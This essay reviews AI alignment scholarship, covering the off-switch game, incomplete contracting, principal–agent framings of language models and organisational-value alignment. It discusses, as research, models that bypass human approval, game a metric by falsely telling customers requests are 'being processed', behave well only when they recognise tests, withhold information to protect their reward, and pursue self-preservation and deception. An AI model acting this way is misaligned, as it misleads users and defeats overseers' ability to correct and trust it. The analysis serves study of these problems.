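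Other readers have made the same mistake. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports that Russell objected to an essay in *Noema* magazine that asked which values AI should serve when people agree on so few. Russell replied that nobody he knew in alignment research wanted to put a single universal set of values into machines.

### What the principles do mathematically

Together, Russell's principles support a calculation, although they sound like moral advice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, sets out this calculation. A robot can take some action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it must choose without knowing how much the action is worth to them.

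Suppose that a care company's AI system could turn on a camera in an elderly client's living room. The system puts the chance that the client would welcome the camera at 0.6, in which case it is worth +10 to the client. With probability 0.4 the client would hate it, and then it is worth −20. The system has three options:

- Turning the camera on without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
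- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking a client who knows the answer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a client who would hate the camera refuses it.

Asking is therefore the best option if it has no drawbacks. The system asks because the answer lets it get the good outcome and avoid the bad one, not because a rule requires it to be polite or obedient.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to defer as

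Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is the unknown worth of the action to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that worth, and E means the average over the system's beliefs. The first term is the value of asking and the second is the value of the best choice without asking. Here Δ is 6 − 0 = 6. If the human allows exactly those actions that do no harm on balance, Δ can never be negative. It is above zero whenever the system thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

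This holds even for a confident system. If the chance of a welcome were 0.95, asking would be worth 9.5 and acting at once 8.5, a difference of only 1. A system that was certain would gain nothing by asking.

The uncertainty also has to be of a kind that people can reduce. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that if no further evidence about the objective can arrive, a machine may as well replace its uncertainty with the average. The average in the camera example is −2, so a system that could learn nothing more would leave the camera off. Asking someone whose answer had nothing to do with what they wanted would not help either. If the client decided by tossing a coin, asking would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Russell needs the third principle because uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask only if it can learn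 something about human preferences from human behaviour.

### What the result assumes

The system must be designed to serve only the client's interests. If its reward function gave it 5 points for every camera it turned on, it would get 5 points by acting and an average of only 3 by asking.

The client also has to be fairly good at judging. If the client gives the wrong answer with probability e, regardless of the stakes, asking is worth 6 − 14e, which stays above zero until the client is wrong about 43% of the time. But the confident system, with a 0.95 chance of a welcome, does better by asking only if the client errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible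 to show the toddler an off switch.

Their formal treatment uses a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the system's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its worth rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the system's best guess. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human make deference more likely, while a strong prior opinion and frequent overruling make it less likely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a compatible result: when the human is not fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

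Asking is also worthwhile only if it imposes a small burden. In the original example, the burden must be less than 6, but for the confident system it can be no more than 1. Burdens above 1 are ordinary in a business, where each request for approval takes up somebody's time.

The original game further assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption, again with Russell as a co-author. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

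| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, because running legacy code can do little harm and the person can't see whether the code is legacy or modern. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares. Garber and colleagues prove that the obvious fixes, giving the human more information or the machine less, sometimes make the machine defer less often.

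Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, and reads the human's answer without error. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information, because information can mislead. Revising beliefs exactly is often too demanding for real computers, and a sufficiently advanced machine might know that it could get this wrong. A "yes" that the machine mishears does the same damage as one the human gives by mistake, so the figures for e above apply to both. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

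These objections show that deference isn't guaranteed to be the best choice, but they don't show that it is usually a bad one. In the camera example, the system would do better to ask unless the client was wrong, or the system misheard, more than four times in ten. The objections matter most for machines that are confident or know things people don't, which are the machines Russell was worried about.

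Developers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who sells a robot to unknown customers and has only market research about them. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Too little uncertainty makes it hard to correct, and too much makes it ineffective. They also concede that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

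### Whether the reason to defer survives the restatement

Han and Nikou's version keeps more of this than the new third principle suggests. Their machine still serves people, starts out uncertain about what they want, and may learn from what they do. Under the usual assumptions, that is enough to make asking worth 6 in the camera example. But "may learn" is weaker than Russell's claim that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, and it allows a designer to supply the values instead.

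However, Han and Nikou leave out Russell's conclusion that a machine should ask, wait or let someone switch it off. They say that AI should be humble, but not that its uncertainty is supposed to give it a reason to accept correction.

Another passage conflicts with that reason. Han and Nikou want AI agents to learn essential goods from people, including safety, healthcare, food and shelter, and meaningful work. They add that programming must make these values primary "where and when needed". Suppose a programmer made safety primary, and the system therefore scored the camera at +10 for every client. Asking the client would then gain nothing, and it would be worse than acting if there were any chance of a wrong answer. Russell calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid. Han and Nikou may have meant something looser, such as a default that people can override, but they do not explain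 how the programming would work.

Their reason for the third principle is that AI may learn from us, so "we need to behave well". This treats human behaviour as an example for the machine to copy, but Russell explicitly rejects copying in the talk and treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. A machine that sees a passport official take bribes to pay for their children's schooling should conclude that the official wants the children to go to school, and help with that rather than take bribes itself. If behaviour is evidence, behaving well for the machine's benefit could mislead it. For example, if a client puts up with the camera out of politeness, the system may wrongly infer that the client doesn't mind it.

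In Han and Nikou's defense, language models learn from human text in a way that is much closer to copying than to Russell's careful inference, so what people write does affect what they produce. Russell's framework also allows people to teach a machine deliberately, by acting differently because it is observing them. As advice to the public, "behave well, because machines are learning from you" is quite sensible.

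The restated third principle fails as a principle of machine design because no machine could break it. It moves the problem from what the system knows to what people are like, which no test of the system can check. A developer could build a system that violated any of Russell's original three principles, and a tester might catch the violation, for example by checking whether the system lets people interrupt it when it is unsure. The restatement dilutes Russell's principles, though it affects the third more than the other two.

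### A review that found almost nothing

The principles take up less than a page of Han and Nikou's paper, which mainly aimed to find out what information systems research had contributed to the subject. Han and Nikou searched several databases and, separately, five journals on AI in information systems and the "basket of 8", a set of leading journals in the field. They looked for original articles in English from 2000 to 2020 that matched search terms such as "artificial intelligence AND human value*" (the asterisk allows different endings). The search returned 327 records. They removed 302 that were duplicates or didn't meet their criteria, and read the remaining 25 in full.

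None of the 25 papers approached AI and human values as Han and Nikou did. Most dealt with technical problems, and very few discussed, even implicitly, how AI affects people, organisations or society. Han and Nikou concluded that the field had "not yet sufficiently contributed" to understanding human values and value alignment.

This search is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. An article on fairness, privacy, autonomy or users' preferences could be entirely about human values without containing the phrase. Han and Nikou also excluded work that focused mainly on ethics because ethics was not their topic, although readers would expect such work to discuss human values. They give no separate figure for these exclusions, so readers can't tell how much they affected the result. The search also covered 21 years, but the phrase "AI alignment" was in use for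 only about the last five.

"As they did" is also a demanding standard, since earlier work cannot contain a new approach. Some of the articles they describe come quite close to the subject. Igor Aleksander argued in 2017 that AI could seriously threaten humanity if algorithms were not aligned with values broader than "pragmatic efficiency". Chanan Glezer, writing in 2003 about software agents that schedule meetings between organisations, was concerned that they interfere with people's ability to specify how much control they want over the software. This concern resembles the off-switch problem in a business setting, and it appeared 13 years before the off-switch game. Another article in the sample, on the "internet of things", found that "value" had social, economic and technical meanings, the ambiguity Russell changed his wording to avoid.

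The review supports a narrower claim, that few articles in these journals mentioned AI together with the phrase "human values" and that none adopted Han and Nikou's framing. It describes its own proposals for future research as tentative and possibly naïve.

Later work doesn't provide a count that would settle the matter. The review by McKinlay and colleagues covered only computer science, though it mentions, as related work, a 2023 theoretical review by Heyder and colleagues of how people and AI agents can interact ethically, with the aim of aligning their values. The limits Han and Nikou set would probably have excluded such a paper because it focused on ethics. A useful count would cover the same journals with a wider set of search terms and report the ethics papers separately.

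### The turn to phenomenology

Han and Nikou had already begun to develop their own answer with the philosopher Eugene Kelly and Eric-Oluf Svee of Stockholm University. They presented it at the European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS), a year before the Bled paper, in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence Alignment with Human Values* (Han, Kelly and colleagues, 2020). The paper urged the field to get ahead of public sentiment about AI and asked how to keep AI aligned with human values from design to use. It started from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in people's experience. *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values* (Han, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) took the argument further in the journal *AI and Society*.

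They borrow two theories, *material values* and *technological mediation*. The theory of material values goes back to the German philosopher Max Scheler, who held that people grasp values through feeling and that some values rank above others whatever a particular person wants. "Material" here means having content, unlike a purely formal rule such as "act only as you could want everyone to act". Technological mediation is the idea that technologies shape how people perceive their situation and what they do in it. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan, which presents an unborn child as a possible patient and its parents as people with a decision to make.

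The Bled paper makes the clearest case for this turn. Han and Nikou cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the view that, as long as philosophers disagree about what human values are, the question of how to align AI with them is moot. They also draw on Iason Gabriel, who separated the technical question of alignment from the normative one and argued that preferences are necessary but may not be enough to guide an AI agent. What people want now can differ greatly from what they would prefer in the longer term, which is a reason to look for something more stable beneath their preferences.

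Han and colleagues (2022) conclude that designers can define a finite set of human values and adapt it to the "stable life tasks" that AI systems will perform, and that technological mediation can then foster alignment between designers and users. This addresses a gap in Russell's approach. Russell accepts that preferences change, that it might be easier for a machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them, and that nobody has settled how a machine should weigh one person's preferences against another's. The attention to use is also valuable because people's values may shift once they live with a system. For example, a client who has lived with a camera for a month may think differently about privacy.

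A finite list of values is partly compatible with Russell's principles, even though he insists that machines should not contain one. Suppose that the list for home care contains safety and privacy. A client who puts safety first gains 10 from the camera, and a client who puts privacy first loses 20. The system can't tell from the list which kind of client it is dealing with, so it still has good reason to ask, unless the designer also fixes the ranking.

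Scheler's theory ranks values, and the Bled paper recommends that researchers "prioritize the critical human values" for different groups of users. Priorities for each group are better than a single ranking for everyone, but they can still hide disagreement within a group. If 60 of a hundred clients would welcome the camera, valued at 10 each, and 40 would hate it, valued at −20 each, installing it for all of them is worth −200 in total and installing it for none is worth 0. Asking each client and installing it only for those who want it is worth 600.

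## Language model alignment recast as a principal–agent problem

Han and Nikou took their principles from a computer scientist, but other business scholars came to AI alignment through the principal–agent problem, a theory their own field had used for decades. This problem arises when someone acts for you, their interests differ from yours, and you can't see everything they know or do. Shareholders have it with a chief executive, and homeowners have it with a builder. The comparison with AI came from a paper by a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and it changed as business scholars adopted it.

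### The reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts from an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Under such a contract, the agent does best by doing what the principal wants.

In practice, nobody can write one. In a longer version from 2018, they imagine a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side expects the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. A reward function has similar gaps, for similar reasons:

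| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in a reward function |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Designers did not foresee it either |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Designers stop adding cases because of the effort |
| Nobody can describe or verify what matters, so no court could enforce a term about it | No known method can train a system on what matters |
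| The parties expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide | Designers plan to revise the reward later, or to let a third party fill the gap |
| One party profits from the gap and keeps quiet | An advanced system that expects a new reward function withholds information to protect the old one |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore plan for misspecification as well as try to prevent it.

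They place safe exploration in the fourth row and treat it as a choice between releasing a system now and waiting for better information about its reward. This is looser than the technical meaning, which concerns the harm a system can cause by trying out actions as it learns.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal comes from law. They illustrate it with Amodei and colleagues' box-moving robot, which knocks over a vase that its reward function doesn't mention. A person paid for each box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases either, would walk around it, because a human contract includes implied terms. Someone who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

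Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's machine would have to predict what the people around it would condemn. They don't want designers to load a fixed list of norms into it, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, but if the patients believe the vase is sacred, they may care a great deal. This programme differs from Russell's. In the camera example, Russell's machine has to work out whether the client wants a camera, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's would also have to work out whether the community accepts cameras in clients' living rooms.

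Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the idea from economics that when nobody can specify a task fully, it may be best to sell the whole business to the agent, who then bears the consequences of every decision. They suggest that an AI system could similarly be rewarded for wider results as well as for its narrow task. For example, a system that labels photographs on a social network could also lose reward when the network gets bad publicity or loses advertisers. These wider results are still proxies, though, and a system could also raise advertising revenue in harmful ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also use Holmström and Milgrom's finding that strong rewards for measured tasks can draw effort away from unmeasured ones.

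### A framework for companies that adopt language models

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025; first presented in 2024) treats a company that adopts a language model as the principal and the model as the agent.

The company's first problem is *hidden characteristics*, facts about the agent that the principal doesn't know at the start, like the faults of a used car. A company can't tell from a model's billions of parameters what the model has learned. The second problem is *hidden actions*, things the agent does after the contract begins that the principal can't verify. Kaltenpoth and Müller give the human example of a software project manager who works with little supervision and would rather deliver poor software than miss a deadline.

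They take four remedies from agency theory and match each to AI techniques.

| Remedy | Meaning | AI techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The principal investigates the agent | Analysing training data, running benchmarks, trying to provoke bad behaviour |
| Signalling | The agent provides information about itself | Data cards and model cards (published descriptions), published benchmark results, datasets of answers that people wrote or checked |
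| Bonding | Incentives tie the agent to the principal's aims | Training on human preferences or example answers, prompting, retrieval of documents, methods for explaining outputs |
| Monitoring | The principal watches what the agent does | A second model that supervises the first, fact-checking, detection of abusive language, rules for choosing words |

Benchmarks appear on both of the first two lines because a published score is a signal, while a company that runs the same test itself is screening.

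Suppose an electricity network operator wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about power cuts and new connections. The operator first defines the task. Kaltenpoth and Müller call this step essential but find no agency problem in it that relates directly to alignment.

Next the operator collects data. It has its own manuals and old customer emails, and it is considering a public dataset too large for anyone on its staff to read in full. A data card describes the dataset's contents and origin. The operator can also search the dataset for errors and bias, but this takes a lot of time, and Kaltenpoth and Müller note that existing analyses mostly look for duplicated text.

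It then compares three models using their model cards, their published scores for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, and its own tests where no results have been published. It also includes attempts to provoke bad answers, such as a disguised request for instructions on bypassing an electricity meter.

The operator now adapts the model it has chosen. Its staff rank answers, and their rankings train a grader whose scores serve as the reward. Kaltenpoth and Müller call this the clearest example of bonding by incentives. A simpler method trains the model directly on pairs of answers, in which people have marked one as accepted and the other as rejected. The operator may also have the assistant look up the relevant manual before it answers, or reason step by step. Kaltenpoth and Müller say that written reasoning makes hidden actions visible, but this is true only if the written steps are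 the ones that produced the answer. The operator then repeats its earlier tests on the adapted model.

Once customers are using the assistant, a supervising model can check each answer and block the bad ones. Another method, DoLa, compares word probabilities in the first and last layers of the network and favours the words whose probability has risen most, which tends to make answers more accurate. As Kaltenpoth and Müller use the term, monitoring doesn't feed anything back into the model, so even if the supervising model catches a wrong reconnection time, the assistant can make the same mistake again.

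This framework has advantages for a manager. Much of the technical literature is about developers and users, and the company between them is easy to overlook. That company chooses the model, adapts it and offers it to customers, who usually blame the company when a chatbot fails. Kaltenpoth and Müller also point out that earlier reviews sort alignment methods into types without making clear when to apply them. Their framework links each check to a stage of the project.

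Kaltenpoth and Müller built their principal–agent account of language model alignment from existing literature reviews, which each of them coded separately before they discussed their differences. They describe the result as a first proof of concept. They did not try it in a company, and there is no evidence yet that companies do better with it.

### Hidden information and badly written objectives

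Kaltenpoth and Müller cite the 2019 paper for their claim that the alignment problem "typically originates from information asymmetries" between an AI system and its designers and users. But that paper traces the problem to differences between the reward function and what people value. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) interprets that paper the same way, treating incomplete contracts as the analogue of misspecified rewards.

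In their 2019 paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do mention hidden information in their summary of contract theory, and it comes up again when they discuss how a designer might find out what a powerful future system takes its reward to be. The last row of their table, where one party keeps quiet, also involves hidden information. But in the longer version they say that such strategic reasons apply less obviously to AI than the others do, because people don't bargain with machines over the reward function.

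Elsewhere, Kaltenpoth and Müller describe the paper more accurately, as an analysis of reward misspecification based on incomplete information. Incomplete information is easy to confuse with asymmetric information. When an unforeseen hurricane destroys the pea crop, the contract has a gap even though the seller knew no more than the buyer. A gap can also remain when both parties see everything. Economists have long studied cases in which buyer and seller can both tell that the work is poor but neither could prove it to a court, so a contract can't usefully depend on quality.

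The same can happen to the electricity operator. Suppose it trains the assistant to maximise the share of conversations that end without involving staff. The assistant can answer carefully, which settles 70% of enquiries and passes the rest to staff. Or it can tell everyone that their request is "being processed", which ends 95% of conversations but settles only 40% of enquiries. The second policy scores higher, so more effective training on the same score would make things worse. Even if the operator read every conversation and understood every calculation inside the model, the assistant would still be pursuing the wrong objective.

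Visibility would still help, because someone who read the conversations might notice the problem and change the score. But noticing it requires an idea of good service that is independent of the score. Visibility also can't reveal a gap before a situation exposes it.

The operator chose this score when it defined the task, the one stage where Kaltenpoth and Müller find no agency problem. Their discussion of the training stage includes part of the 2019 argument, warning that the data or the reward may underrepresent some situations. However, they classify the results as hidden actions, which suggests that the company should examine the model more closely, when it may instead need to review its own instructions.

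In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) separates the two problems. He treats information asymmetry as one of four issues, alongside authority, loyalty and further delegation. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may hire other agents. A full record of the agent's actions would not answer these questions. Kolt looks for principles that might answer them in the common law of agency, an approach close to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's idea of implied terms.

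### Hallucination

Kaltenpoth and Müller call hallucination, meaning factually incorrect or unfaithful answers, a main alignment concern for language models. They follow a widely used standard that an aligned model should be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty in this standard includes giving accurate information and showing how confident the model is, so it is reasonable to classify hallucination as an alignment problem. Hallucination fits less well into agency theory, where a hidden action normally serves the agent's own interests.

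Some false answers do come from a badly written objective. Suppose the operator's assistant has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly when the power will return. If the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores 0.1 on average and admitting ignorance scores 0, so training will favour guessing. If the grader also deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so training will favour admitting ignorance.

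Other false answers come from missing information rather than from the model's objectives. If the operator changed its connection fee last week, the model may give the old fee because nobody has given it the new one. Retrieving the current price list fixes that error, but it doesn't correct a tendency to guess. A manager who calls both cases alignment problems, or hidden actions, still has to find out which one caused the false answer.

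### Where the analogy strains

Economists usually take an agent's interests as given. A project manager, for example, already wants a quiet life and a good salary, and the employer designs a bonus around those wants. A developer, by contrast, uses training to shape what an AI system is disposed to do. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) treats the question of how to give an agent its goals as different from, and in some sense more fundamental than, the one addressed in principal–agent theory. The principal has to work out what it wants, give the system those goals, and get the system to turn them into the right actions.

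Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield anticipated this objection. They call it a "seemingly critical difference" that human agents have interests of their own while a designer sets an AI system's goal. They reply that the system pursues the stated reward, which may differ from what the designer wanted. Once training has begun, that reward and the designer's wishes can conflict much as two people's interests do. This justifies borrowing from economics, but it doesn't mean that every borrowed remedy will work the same way.

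Bonding changes the most. Kaltenpoth and Müller say that giving a model higher reward for excellent answers is "the same strategy" as paying bonuses for excellent project management. A bonus works because the manager wants the money, and it may stop working when the payments stop. Reward in training changes the model itself, and the finished model normally answers customers without receiving any reward. Training is here more like forming someone's habits than paying them. The reward-seeking models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments are more like the manager, since they adjusted their behaviour to what they believed a grader would reward.

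Signalling is difficult for another reason. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the classic model, in which a degree is evidence of an applicant's ability because it is harder for less able people to get. If a degree raises someone's pay by 2 and takes effort equivalent to 1 for an able applicant but 3 for a less able one, only the able applicant gains by getting it. But a careless developer can write a reassuring model card about as easily as a careful one, unless somebody checks it and punishes false claims. The developer, not the model, writes the card, and the developer is a business with its own interests and a real contract with the electricity operator. Ordinary agency theory may therefore apply better to the operator's relationship with the developer than to its relationship with the model.

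Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system could signal its alignment by being willing to ask for human input. This willingness is evidence of alignment if being corrected is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well aligned one. They also note that an advanced system could cheat by asking often about harmless matters and never about the ones where it disagrees.

Screening relies on the agent behaving the same way in the test as it will at work. Suppose that 20% of candidate models would behave badly with customers, and that the operator's tests pass every good model and catch 90% of the bad ones. About 2% of the models that pass are then bad. If half of the bad models recognise the tests and behave well during them, the figure rises to about 12%. A pass would look the same to the operator in both cases. Job applicants also behave well in interviews, but employers have long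 experience of judging how far to discount that.

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. If the operator's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, it makes two serious mistakes a day. Staff who read a random 1% of conversations would find one of these mistakes about every 50 days. A supervising model could read every conversation, but it may have the same blind spots as the assistant.

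Economists' formal models may be less helpful than their vocabulary. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?*, found that most of these models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. The boat that circled for points did something its designers had not thought of, so such a model would leave out the behavior that caused the problem. After searching extensively and asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found two models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Since results in this literature depend heavily on the details of each model, a finding about salespeople or executives may not hold for software.

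They were asking about catastrophic risks from very capable systems, so the shortage of models in which the principal is weaker than the agent matters less for a customer service assistant. They add that most models assume enforceable contracts. A reader objected that the "contract" with an AI is just a metaphor for what the system is motivated to do, so the system would enforce it on itself. That objection holds only if training produces the motivation that the designer specified.

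*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defends the analogy. It cites evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive people or other agents. If so, they have the hidden information and conflicting interests that define a principal–agent problem. The paper also argues that AI researchers' new terms for this scheming, such as "deferred subversion", already have definitions in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants. On this view, the analogy fits best when training has gone badly wrong, and much less well when a model is mistaken or follows a company's careless instructions exactly.

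### Delegation to "agentic" systems

Information systems scholars have also developed their own theory. In 2021, Baird and Maruping argued in *MIS Quarterly* that the field had treated computer systems as passive tools. They proposed studying *delegation* instead, because newer, "agentic" systems can take on rights and responsibilities for a task. Svensson and Keller (2024), in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration*, explain that either a person or a system can hand over a task as the *delegator* or accept it as the *proxy*. (This sense of "proxy" is unrelated to the proxies in reward hacking.) Each party has abilities and resources, preferences, and a role. The delegator appraises the proxy, the two distribute rights and responsibilities, and then they coordinate, for example by monitoring progress.

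The theory can account for mismatched goals through preferences, but it doesn't make matching goals the central problem, whereas AI alignment does. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 students in Sweden who had used ChatGPT for programming assignments. They note that chatbots have preferences "built into them" by training on human feedback. Yet the students' recurring judgements were about whether the chatbot could do the task, understand the question, fit the answer to their case, explain itself and work quickly, not about what its training had taught it to favour. Students with low-stakes coursework may have had little reason to consider this, and one of their own teachers conducted the interviews, so the result may not hold for managers.

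Later researchers have often studied when people delegate. Strunk, Banh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 articles in *To Delegate or Not to Delegate?* and identified six factors that influence the decision. But a person's willingness to delegate to a system doesn't show whether it will pursue the right goal.

Two papers come closer to that question. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) applies Baird and Maruping's theory to an investor who asks a language model to read a company filing and recommend an action. The model may find the right passage but give a recommendation that the passage didn't affect. An investor who checks only the passage will then trust the recommendation too much. The model has failed to achieve the delegated objective, but not necessarily because its goals conflict with the investor's. It may just be bad at using what it finds. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws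 on agency theory's point that shared goals matter when a principal can't fully monitor an agent. The paper suggests that alignment may therefore matter more when people let a system act than when they ask it for advice.

### When the AI system delegates to people

Baird and Maruping's theory also allows a system to delegate to a person. In *Task delegation from AI to humans*, Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) studied this case, with the AI system as principal and the worker as agent. They narrowed 970 search results to 19 relevant papers and interviewed 13 experts, including company founders, data scientists and academics.

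One of their examples is Vara's breast cancer screening software. The software assesses each mammogram, handles those it can classify with high confidence and refers the others to a radiologist. According to a study they cite, this arrangement was more accurate than either the software or a radiologist alone. They also cite experiments by Fügener and colleagues in which AI systems delegated better than people, because people are poor judges of their own abilities and of how hard a task is.

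Information is now hidden on both sides. The worker can't see why the system assigns a task, and the system may lack information about the worker's strengths, current workload or unrecorded circumstances. The conflicts of interest are moral, practical and economic. A worker may find an instruction unethical, dislike a change of routine, or fear that the system will take their job. Some experts warned that fearful workers might feed the system false data to make it perform worse. Suggested remedies include a minimum amount of daily work, financial incentives and more attractive follow-up tasks.

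AI researchers usually ask how to make a system serve people's aims, but Guggenberger and colleagues ask, in part, how to get workers to serve the system's aim. In agency theory, a worker's decision to ignore an instruction counts as a hidden action by the agent. But the experts said that these systems can lack context and moral judgement, so a radiologist who overrides the software may be correcting the misalignment rather than causing it.

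Guggenberger and colleagues offer some safeguards against this. Their experts all wanted a way for the system to hand control back to a person, and several called for an ethical framework to limit what the system may do. The researchers also argue that a human must still set the overriding target and bear legal responsibility. But the study also includes suggestions that workers may sometimes need to feel in control even when they aren't, and that in some settings it might be better not to tell them that their instructions come from an AI system. These suggestions conflict with the safeguards because, although they might increase compliance, they would also make workers less likely to question a bad instruction. A human-set target also doesn't guarantee that the goals match, because the manager who sets it may want something quite different from the radiologist or the patient.

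## Alignment with a company's own values

If a human has to set an AI system's target, someone must decide whose wishes it should express. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ran four randomised experiments to test whether people's trust in the creator of an AI system carries over to the system. Trust carried over more when the creator could steer the system, and less when the user could steer it or when the system was more autonomous. They concluded that developers need to consider whose goals and values a system should match, and that no single set of goals and values will suit everyone.

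More recent business papers define alignment by a particular standard. In two of them, the standard is the values or policy of the organisation that runs the system, and in a third it is whatever the user authorised.

### When a recommendation contradicts company policy

In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) defines organisational-AI misalignment as a "structural inconsistency" between an organisation's stated policy (its "Talk") and its AI system's recommendation (the "Walk"). For example, a firm might promise to hire for diversity but use software that keeps recommending the same kind of candidate.

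The study presented 349 employees with a hiring decision. It drew on the *psychological contract*, a person's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. Misalignment made employees feel more strongly that someone had broken this contract. That feeling lowered their trust in the system's integrity (their belief that it keeps to acceptable principles) and made them less willing to rely on its recommendation. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

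Employees who thought AI was less opaque were more likely to rely on it when they trusted it, but they also reacted more strongly to a breach. Perhaps people who think they understand a system find it harder to excuse what it does. In a follow-up analysis, Ghasemaghaei compared a policy that put performance first with one that emphasised diversity and inclusion. The backlash was stronger under the second, more value-laden policy. If later studies confirm this, a firm that advertises its principles risks a stronger backlash when its AI breaches them than a firm that promises only to hire the best performer.

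Lower reliance isn't necessarily a bad result. If the software does ignore company policy, recruiters should rely on it less, and their suspicion may be the firm's only safeguard.

A structural inconsistency is also hard to recognise from one recommendation. Suppose a firm wants at least 40% of its new staff to come from under-represented groups, and 42 of the 100 candidates its software recommends do. The software meets the policy, but a recruiter who sees only one of the other 58 candidates might think it doesn't.

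Ghasemaghaei's definition specifies whose standard counts, which many definitions of value alignment do not. But it leaves out the cause of the mismatch. The software may have learned to maximise a bad proxy, it may be inaccurate, or its supplier may never have seen the policy. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only the first resembles reward hacking.

In *Editorial Introduction*, which introduces the journal issue containing the study, Zwass (2026) describes matching AI systems' recommendations to a firm's stated policies as one of the main challenges for organisations that rely on AI. Zwass adds that the study offers practical advice on increasing alignment and on managing employees' expectations of AI. Managing expectations could raise trust without changing the recommendations. Ghasemaghaei's advice in an interview with Isaacs (2026), *How will AI impact the workforce?*, goes further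 and includes auditing systems for bias, being open about how the firm uses AI, and keeping meaningful human oversight.

### A firm's values as a formula

Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, write a firm's values as a utility function, a formula that scores each possible decision, and then train language models to follow it. In the terms of principal–agent theory, they give the AI agent several principals: shareholders, employees, customers and society. The formula is

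U = (θ_SH·W_SH^ρ + θ_EM·W_EM^ρ + θ_CU·W_CU^ρ + θ_SOC·W_SOC^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Each W is what a decision is worth to one group. For shareholders (SH) it is profit, and for employees (EM) it is pay above the least they would work for. For customers (CU) it is the most they would have paid minus what they paid. For society (SOC) it is the harm from production, such as pollution, that the firm doesn't prevent, counted as a negative number.

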